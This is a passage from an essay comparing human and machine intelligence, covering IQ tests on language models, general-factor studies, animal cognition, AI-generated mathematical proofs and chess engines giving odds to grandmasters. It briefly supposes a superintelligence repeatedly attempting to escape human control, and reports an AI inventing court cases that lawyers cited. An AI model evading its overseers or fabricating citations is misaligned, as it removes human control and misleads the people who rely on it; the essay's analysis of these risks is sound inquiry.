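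The condition can fail between groups of people too. For much of the twentieth century, average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined several sets of scores in 2004, they found that the tests weren't invariant between generations, so greater intelligence can't fully explain the rise.

Sühr and colleagues mainly use personality tests to illustrate the danger. Test-takers rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I am outgoing" on a scale from 1 to 5. Opposite statements, such as "I am quiet", are scored in reverse. A model that strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on the first statement and 1 on the second, which averages to 3. Human averages range from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait, so the model seems to have a fairly normal personality. Some models apparently do answer this way.

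Ability tests are harder to pass by accident. A model can't solve difficult equations by giving the same answer every time, so a high score is good evidence that it can solve equations of that kind, but much weaker evidence about anything else. A person who passes the bar exam probably also knows not to invent court cases, because people who learn the law usually learn that too. We can't assume the same of a model. Sühr and colleagues mention that a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

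### Wide gaps inside one score

In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models an IQ test with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports that the smallest models scored between 89 and 110 and the largest between 111 and 131. The best models scored about 125 on text questions but only about 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. No model got more than 20% on missing-number puzzles, and every model got zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern.

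The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the uneven pattern persisted in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of its tests was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. It used the normal picture version and one with strings of symbols instead. People get about 81% of the picture puzzles right, but in a small pilot they got only 43–44% of the text ones, whether or not they had answers to choose from. The models did better with text than with pictures. The choice of format therefore partly determines whether people or machines look more intelligent.

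People and machines also failed at different parts of another task, finding tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly reopening any. The 11 human participants had some trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several still did very badly when given pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added a text description of the picture.

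But the difference may be shrinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on largely the same versions of the tasks that people found hard. The other eight models showed no such agreement, or tended to do worse where people did better. The comparison included so few people that this is only weak evidence that human tests could become more suitable for machines as they improve.

### One factor across hundreds of models

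Researchers can also look for a single dimension of machine intelligence by comparing machines with one another. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, or g, which accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

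In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a similar factor in AI. They took public test results for 3,862 language models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 newer tests.

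By this measure, AI models have a stronger general factor than people do. This may be partly because the tests were less varied than those in a good human IQ test and included no spatial puzzles. But Ilić and Gignac point out that even the purely verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60. Models also don't get tired or lose concentration, so their scores contain less noise, which raises the correlations.

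The factor may have weakened since then. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models into four periods by release date and compared their results on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | General factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
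| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He connects the fall from 92% to 64% with the arrival of models such as OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering. These models were especially good at hard mathematics and science, while others did relatively well on tests of broad recall. He concludes that AI models are developing different kinds of ability instead of converging on a single general intelligence.

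That is a lot to conclude from four models, and Krakauer says himself that he can't confirm the last figure statistically. The fall is also less dramatic than it looks. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the general factor's share by his method is

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four tests, the share would be 25% even if the tests were uncorrelated. If they correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, as they do in people, it would be 59% to 63%. So if the 64% is right, the newest models in his sample had about as strong a general factor as people have. When he combined the models from all periods, the share stayed above 90%.

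### What the factor might be

A general factor can appear without a general ability. If we tested children aged 4 to 16 together, those with bigger feet would have larger vocabularies, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. AI models could show the same effect, since newer ones are better at nearly everything. Krakauer checked this on a slightly larger set of five tests by subtracting the average improvement over time from each model's scores. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

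Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed models' results on 19 varied tasks, such as following a chain of true and false statements or spotting the funny misspelling of a band's name. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. He suspects that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is a stand-in for model size, though size doesn't explain the remaining correlation of 0.48.

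Shared training data could explain much of the rest. Companies train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and a model that has learned more law from it has probably learned more medicine and history as well. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the three groups of knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so high that they were practically the same test. Companies also try to do well on all the tests their customers look at. None of these studies can separate the effect of shared data from that of a real general ability, because nearly all the models have learned from similar text.

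Even if machines had a real general ability, that wouldn't put them on the same scale as people, because a factor describes only the differences within the group tested. Restaurants with good food tend to have good service and good wine, so we could calculate a general factor of restaurant quality. We could do the same for hotels, using beds, showers and breakfasts. But we couldn't use the two factors to say whether a particular restaurant was better than a hotel.

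### Eighteen scales instead of one

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this problem, which is to rate the questions instead of ranking the test-takers. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. A zero means that the question doesn't require that ability. Five people rated a sample of the questions. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with theirs, so the researchers used it to rate all 16,108 questions. They then tested 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

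In the preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give a simple example with four scales. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system is only at level 2. Comparing averages would not predict this failure, since the system's average ability (2.25) is well above the question's average demand (1.25).

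The profiles also explain some contradictory reports about AI. A fairly small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another, so people could cite its results as evidence that AI can reason or that it can't. The model's reasoning abilities were between levels 4 and 5. The easier test mostly required level 2 or below, while the harder one often required level 4 or 5.

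Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict individual answers. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, their method correctly identified which was which about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the questions came from tests that were new to the method, it was right 75% of the time.

Because the levels don't depend on who else takes the test, a person could in principle have a profile on the same scales as a machine. This makes the scales the best candidate so far for a shared measure. But they cover only tasks in language, not moving around or handling objects. They also have very few questions at the top level, so researchers would have to extend them a long way to measure a superintelligence. And because each profile consists of 18 numbers, if a person scores higher on some scales and a machine on others, the profiles don't show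 which is more intelligent overall.

### Squirrels and strange intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks nothing could settle the question. His 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* attacked the idea of a ladder of intelligence with insects near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence above them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than any of us at arithmetic. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also thought that no mind could be best at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs.

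Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of the argument. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. A mind can be good at some goals in some environments and bad at others, so to give it a single score we would have to decide how much each of them counts. They think any such decision would be arbitrary. Imagine marking a person and a machine out of 100 on two tasks:

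| | Proving theorems | Folding laundry | Average | Average if laundry counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 90 | 55 | 67 |
| Machine | 95 | 30 | 62.5 | 52 |

The machine is more intelligent by one average and the person by the other, and it isn't clear what fact could make one average correct. Real tests have the same problem. MMLU, a popular test of knowledge for AI models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average across questions counts law nearly six times as much as chemistry, though Sühr and colleagues see no reason to think law is a better indicator of general intelligence.

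Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a strange intelligence because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a human to see. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs don't understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that these errors might look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't make them. On their view, a system can make silly mistakes and still be intelligent. They also deny that a high IQ shows that a system has broad abilities.

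This is a good reason to distrust Son's numbers, and it counts against any picture that places ants, people and machines on a single line. But it doesn't show that every comparison between minds is meaningless, or that the gap between people and a machine must be small.

### A formula for universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to solve the weighting problem in 2007. They wanted a measure that would apply to any possible agent and wouldn't depend on what humans happen to be good at. Their formula is

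Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that gives it observations and rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The formula adds up V across every environment that a computer could produce, and each extra bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight in the sum. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

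The formula is precise, but nobody can use it to give a person or a machine an exact score, because mathematicians have proved that no program can find K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language, since an environment that takes a long program in one language may take a short one in another. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that this makes the measure entirely subjective. In a language contrived for the purpose, the simplest environment could be one that rewards the agent for doing nothing, and a passive agent would then get nearly the highest possible score. Choosing a language therefore still means choosing the weights, a choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider arbitrary.

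The formula doesn't support "10,000 times smarter" either. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If people scored 0.5, nothing could be more than twice as intelligent. The scale has no useful zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does, so even a stone would score a little. The formula also doesn't measure speed. The environment waits for the agent to act, so a mind that thought a million times faster than a person but made the same choices would get the same score.

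### Better at every task

Good's and Bostrom's definitions don't need a formula of this kind, because they compare machines with people one task at a time.

Suppose a second machine scored 95 at proving theorems and 95 at folding laundry. The person in the table scored 20 and 90, so the machine has the higher average whether laundry counts double, half or a thousand times as much. In general, if a<sub>i</sub> is the machine's score on task i and b<sub>i</sub> is the person's, and a<sub>i</sub> is greater than b<sub>i</sub> for every task, then

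Σ w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub> > Σ w<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>

for any positive weights w<sub>i</sub>. The choice of weights, which made it impossible to rank the first machine, no longer matters. We don't even need interval scales, since it is enough to know who did better at each task. Kelly is therefore wrong that "smarter than humans" has to be meaningless. It has a clear meaning for a machine that beats people at everything.

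Bostrom requires a superintelligence to be ahead only in "virtually all" domains. The few exceptions this allows would rarely change the overall result. If a machine beat people at 99 of 100 tasks and lost the other by the same margin, people would be ahead overall only if that one task counted for more than the other 99 combined.

Kelly doubts that such a machine is likely, as do Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Kelly argues that specialised tools beat general ones. That may be true, but a superintelligence would only have to beat people, and it could use specialised tools itself, just as we use calculators. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths for as long as machines work differently from brains. That seems plausible, but it matters a great deal which strengths people keep. Being unable to plan ahead would probably make a machine much less dangerous, while being unable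 to fold laundry might make no difference.

The ant comparison doesn't require superiority at everything, since people aren't better than ants at every task. Ants can walk up a wall, follow a faint chemical trail and clean the inside of a narrow pipe, and we can't do any of these without equipment. The ants at Hawking's dam still drown, because people can build dams and ants can't stop them. An intelligence with some odd weaknesses might have that much power over people. So the ant comparison could be right even if IQ is useless for comparing people with machines.

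But the task-by-task argument shows who is ahead without showing by how much. A runner who is 1% faster than you at every distance will beat you in every race, yet nobody would say she is as far above you as you are above an ant. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would be that far above us has to name the tasks that matter and show that its margin on them would be enormous.

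## Studies of animal and human minds: is the next step like the step from ant to human?

Ants can't build a hydroelectric dam, even slowly or badly. If a machine could be as far above people as people are above ants, it should be able to do important things that we couldn't do at all. We can't observe such a machine, but we can ask what separates an ant from a person, and whether another step of the same kind is possible.

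### Counting neurons

The usual estimate for an ant is about 250,000 neurons, which is probably too high for the smaller species. In 2021 R. Keating Godfrey and colleagues dissolved the brains of 32 species of ants, bees and wasps, counted the cell nuclei, and found that ants have unusually few brain cells for their size. The usual estimate for a human, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. The mathematician Alain Goriely argued in 2025 that such a small sample supports only a wide range, roughly 60 to 100 billion.

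On the usual figures, a person has 344,000 times as many neurons as an ant. Other animals show that this ratio doesn't measure the gap in intelligence, although Son used neuron counts in much that way in his goldfish comparison. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, and nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. A chimpanzee has an estimated 28 billion, about a third of the human number. If intelligence followed neuron count, elephants would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. A leafcutter colony with five million workers would be even further above us, with about 15 times as many neurons as one person.

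So the neuron count leaves out what matters most, which is how the neurons connect and what they have learned. It does show how few neurons an ant has, which makes the ant's abilities more surprising.

### What ants can and can't do

A desert ant wanders looking for food and then runs straight home. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let ants walk 10 metres to some food, then glued stilts made of pig bristles to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. The ants on stilts ran about 50% too far before looking for the nest, and those with shortened legs stopped a little over halfway. Desert ants apparently judge distance by something like counting steps. Other ants can learn to associate a smell with sugar after a single reward and remember it for days. In one small European species, an ant that knows where food is will lead another there, waiting whenever the follower falls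 behind. The leader would get there about four times faster alone, and some biologists count this as teaching.

Ant colonies can make better decisions than their members. When a single ant chooses between two nests, adding a third, clearly worse one can change its preference, and people make the same mistake when they shop. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found in 2011 that whole colonies didn't make this mistake. Each scout usually assesses only one or two sites, so few ants ever make the misleading comparison, and the colony's choice depends on how fast scouts recruit others to each site.

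Tabea Dreyer and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people different-sized versions of the same puzzle, which was to move a T-shaped object through two narrow slits. Groups of ants did better than single ants, partly because a group kept going in one direction for longer. Single people planned ahead and did better than the ants. But groups of people who weren't allowed to speak or gesture did no better than individuals, and sometimes did worse. Human cooperation seems to depend on communication in a way that ants' cooperation doesn't.

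Ants communicate mainly by chemicals, each of which has a fairly fixed effect. Dead ants give off oleic acid, and in 1958 Edward O. Wilson and colleagues put the acid on live ants. Nestmates carried the treated ants to the refuse pile, still kicking, and did so again each time the treated ants returned, until they had cleaned themselves. An ant has no way to reply that it is alive. Ants also can't discuss a dam that doesn't exist yet or agree what each side will do next week, and nothing suggests that an ant near a construction site is aware of the engineers or their plans.

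People already have all these abilities when dealing with machines. We can ask an AI system what it intends, propose terms to it and suspect it of lying. That was Grace's point about trade, and it holds however large the gap becomes. But we can't learn from a list of what ants lack whether people lack some further ability, because we might be as unable to identify it as ants are to identify language.

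### Apes and two-year-olds

Chimpanzees are a better guide to what the last step up involved, because their ancestors and ours separated only about six or seven million years ago. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under moving cups or judging which plate held more. Others were about dealing with somebody else, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution. The average scores were roughly as follows:

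| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The biggest difference was in social learning. After an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a plastic tube, most of the children copied the method, but hardly any of the apes did. However, chimpanzees were about three times as successful as children at using a stick to pull in something out of reach.

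The primatologists Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal objected that the comparison was unfair because the children learned from a member of their own species, often with a parent in the room, while the apes had to learn from humans. Apes may well copy other apes more readily. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary had failed for three months to work out how to get peanuts from a box. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned how to do it. So chimpanzees can learn from one another, though the children in Herrmann's study learned after a short demonstration.

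Chimpanzees can also have very good short-term memory. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu in Kyoto. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 80% of the trials right, and university students got about 40%. The result became famous as evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

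But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people a lot of practice, and those two matched him. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result the next year. So the test shows only that a chimpanzee can do about as well as a trained person at one narrow task, not that chimpanzees remember better than we do.

On other memory tasks, apes do much worse. Johan Lind and colleagues (2023) tried to teach bonobos to distinguish a blue square followed by a yellow one from the same squares in the opposite order. The bonobos still had great trouble after some 2,000 attempts, whereas people understood after a few. Remembering order matters for language, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ only in word order, and for planning, since a plan is a sequence of steps.

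### Brains or culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that human power comes less from clever individuals than from cumulative culture, the knowledge that people inherit, improve a little and pass on. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who became stranded at Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861. They survived for a while on flour from a fern called nardoo, which the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe, but Burke and Wills didn't copy every step. Both died, probably in part because raw nardoo destroys vitamin B1. A third man, John King, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had normal human brains, but these were of little use without the local knowledge.

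People can even improve things they don't understand. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its spokes. Each student had five tries and passed the last two designs to the next student in a chain of five. The wheels got considerably faster along the chain, but the last students understood the physics no better than the first.

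Herrmann's results fit this view well. Two-year-olds were no better than chimpanzees at handling the physical world, but they were much better at learning from others, which gives a child access to what its society knows. However, adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and the tests can't show how much of that advantage comes from learning and how much from brain growth after age two.

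Culture also isn't enough without a brain that can absorb it. Starting in 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a baby chimpanzee called Gua alongside their son Donald for nine months. Donald began to copy Gua's barks for food. Gua was ahead of him at first in several ways, including obeying spoken requests, but she never said a word.

I think a modest change in individual brains let our ancestors build up culture, and culture explains most of the remaining difference between humans and other animals. This is a weaker claim than Henrich's phrase "collective brains" might suggest.

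### Machines that start with our culture

If culture made most of the difference between chimpanzees and people, machines can't gain a similar advantage over us simply by having a culture, because we already have one. Current AI models also start by learning from our culture, including its languages, mathematics and ideas about fairness, so they share far more concepts with us than we share with ants.

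But machines can pass on what they learn much more efficiently. A child needs about 20 years to learn a small part of what humanity knows, and the next child has to start from the beginning. When one copy of a model learns something through training, its owner can copy the result exactly. Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable values of eight bits each. A connection that carries 100 billion bits a second would transfer them all in 80 seconds. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for people, it would take about 25,000 years. This comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, because a teacher doesn't need to send a student a whole brain, but teaching a skill still takes much longer than 80 seconds.

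More minds also produce more culture, though not in proportion. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools across ten preindustrial Pacific island societies. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times the population but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool. A million copies of one AI model might show even sharper diminishing returns, because they would tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things.

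Machines could therefore build on human knowledge faster than people can keep up, without having any ability that we lack. Conitzer describes a mild version of this, in which an AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People would be clearly inferior, but unlike ants, they could still usefully take part in decisions with enough effort and help.

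### Is anything beyond us?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that no mind could be above us as we are above ants. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory, and that a person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program, one step at a time. A superintelligence might have more speed and memory, but people can add to theirs with notebooks and machines.

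One objection to Deutsch's view is that an ant's brain might also be able to run any program if it had unlimited memory. Defenders of the view reply that nobody can teach an ant to do this, whereas people can learn to and even invented the idea. On their account, the only jump to general understanding came somewhere between insects and us, and no further jump is possible.

The weak point is the move from carrying out a program to understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing what the symbols mean. Somebody who worked through a superintelligence's reasoning with a pencil might understand it no better. It is also unclear who counts as universal. Some adults never learn algebra, even with patient teaching. If understanding comes in degrees among people, it could extend beyond the cleverest person.

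The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can understand things rats can't, and people can understand things monkeys can't, so he saw no reason to think the series ends with us. He thought consciousness has a natural explanation in the brain, but that our minds may be closed to it.

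Daniel Dennett replied to McGinn that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them. We do understand McGinn's question about consciousness, which suggests that its answer isn't beyond us in the way that physics is beyond monkeys. This is a fair reply about consciousness, but it doesn't apply to questions that nobody has been able to ask.

Conitzer, whose ant memoirs depend on the ants being unable to understand what people do for them, also doubts that humans can understand everything important. He finds it implausible that evolution has already brought us near a peak, given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture could extend our understanding without limit, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. As evidence against it, he cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively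 after a century. But if quantum physics is at the edge of human understanding, we can do a great deal even there, since physicists use the theory to design lasers and predict experiments with great accuracy.

Neither side has a decisive argument, because Deutsch can't go through every truth and show that we could learn it, and McGinn can't describe a truth that we could never grasp. For the ant comparison, though, it may matter more whether people could understand something in time. Soldiers who had never seen gunpowder could have learned how it works in a few weeks, but that didn't help them if their walls fell sooner.

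### Reading the Unique Games proof

In October 2026 specialists could read the work of a machine that had beaten them at their own subject. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles with many rules. You can picture such a puzzle as a large set of dials, each with the same number of settings. Each rule links two dials, and for any setting of one it allows exactly one setting of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve. You can choose a setting for one dial, use the rules to set the others, and try a different first setting if that fails. If only 99% of the rules can hold, this method fails because you don't know which rules to ignore.

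Khot conjectured that, with enough settings, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the problem can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation. When Dor Minzer, a leading expert at MIT, received a message on 11 September prompted by rumours of an AI proof, he first thought it was a joke.

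OpenAI released the proof on 6 October, among 372 results, with a version that the proof checker Lean had verified. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the messages that Dana Moshkovitz sent that evening to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. She has worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", which she also called "some alien craziness". A code here rewrites a short message as a much longer string, so that a reader can test whether the string is genuine by checking a few places. Moshkovitz recognised that this code was neither of the two standard kinds, the long code and the short code, and that it was recursive, meaning that it uses smaller versions of itself.

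She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it scattered related claims across many pages. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what the code's test guarantees, and Astra answered by combining claims from all over the paper. She also suspected that a different code might give a more natural proof.

Her messages suggest that the idea was within her reach. Within hours she could say what kind of object the new code was, how it differed from the ones she knew and what she would have preferred. An ant can't assess a dam in this way. Part of the difficulty was also bad writing rather than depth. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. Gasarch expects that people will eventually understand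 the new proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but that it will take time.

A later result shows that people can sometimes do this before publishing. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on a problem that had been open for decades. The problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without using randomness. They say that AI generated all the main ideas. The three then checked the work carefully and simplified it.

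These cases are only a limited test of McGinn's view, because people asked all the questions and the machines answered in mathematics that people had invented. Even if a superintelligence's best ideas needed concepts we couldn't form, it might still write proofs we could follow when it worked on our problems. The proofs are better evidence about time than about McGinn's view.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results took on average about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so one system working continuously could have produced them all in less than seven weeks. If an expert needed a month to understand each paper, understanding them all would take 31 years of work. Many experts can share that work, but many copies of the system can also run at once.

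Proofs can also be too long for anyone to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean version has 17.4 million lines. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, one person would take about 24 years to read it, and might finish without knowing why the theorem is true. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will take years to reconstruct the ideas because they "move only at biological speeds", and wonders how many more results like this will arrive in the meantime.

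The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs haven't done so. Mathematicians may have good reason to want insight from a proof, but a machine can use a theorem before anyone has that insight. In an update to his October post, Aaronson wrote that once mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new uses for them, some practical. He saw this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work, unless people are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models.

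## Games and simulations: how far greater ability decides the outcome

The engineer in Hawking's dam example has concrete, diggers and permission to flood the valley, as well as greater intelligence than the ants. To learn how much the difference in intelligence contributes, we would have to give the ants some of her other advantages and see whether they still lost. Nobody can do this with ants, but chess players have done something similar for centuries. When two players are badly matched, the stronger one can start without a piece, which is called giving odds.

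### What a rating difference means

Chess players measure ability with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If d is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's average score per game should be

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

| Rating difference | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
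| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

A chess player with an 800-point rating advantage scores 99 points in every 100 games, so another 400 rating points can add less than one point to that score. A much smaller gap than the one between ants and people is enough to make defeat nearly certain. A good club player rated 1,800 is about 1,000 points below the best human players and would score roughly three points against them in 1,000 games.

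Much weaker players do occasionally win. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko, who missed several strong attacking chances. Players of Esipenko's class are usually rated around 2,700. With a gap of about 840 points, the formula gives the weaker player one point in roughly 127 games. Liukasemsarn's real chances were probably better, because children often improve faster than their ratings do.

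Repeating a contest helps whichever side needs to win only once, because small chances add up. A side with a 1% chance of success at each attempt has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Repetition would therefore help people if a superintelligence had to win every time to stay in power, but it would help the superintelligence if people had to stop its every attempt to escape their control.

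### Without a knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers develop. Since 2024, versions of it have given odds to some of the strongest players in the world on Lichess, a chess website. Most of these games were fast. A time limit of 3+2 gives a player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move, which is five minutes for a game of 60 moves. The main results were as follows:

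| Opponent | Leela started without | Opponent's time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | A knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | A knight | Mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | A knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | A knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
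| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | A rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | A queen, against a missing knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Everyone named in the table is a grandmaster, and Caruana was second in the official world rankings when he lost. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen. Larry Kaufman, also a grandmaster, runs the programs on his home computers. He offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 games when it gave up a queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong won the prize, and Xiong had a losing record on his first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

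So a large enough gap in skill can make up for a rook or even a queen, at least when the weaker side has to hurry. People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang lost six and drew four of his ten games at 3+2, but won one and drew three of his other four. Benjamin, rated more than 200 points below Liang, won his match with an hour on his clock while Leela spent only about a second on each move.

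The rook games give a rough estimate of how much extra thinking time helps the human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2,909 against top grandmasters at 3+2, but like one rated only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The Jerusalem players had about 24 times as long to think, and the difference of nearly 600 points is enough to turn an even match into a 97% score. In slow games, removing a rook instead of a knight seems to lower Leela's performance by only about 200 points. The effect of time may be somewhat smaller than this comparison implies, because most of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings.

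Even with an extra rook and plenty of time, people had to play very well to beat the chess engine Leela. Lichess uses a chess engine to score how accurate each player's moves are. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage and kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something.

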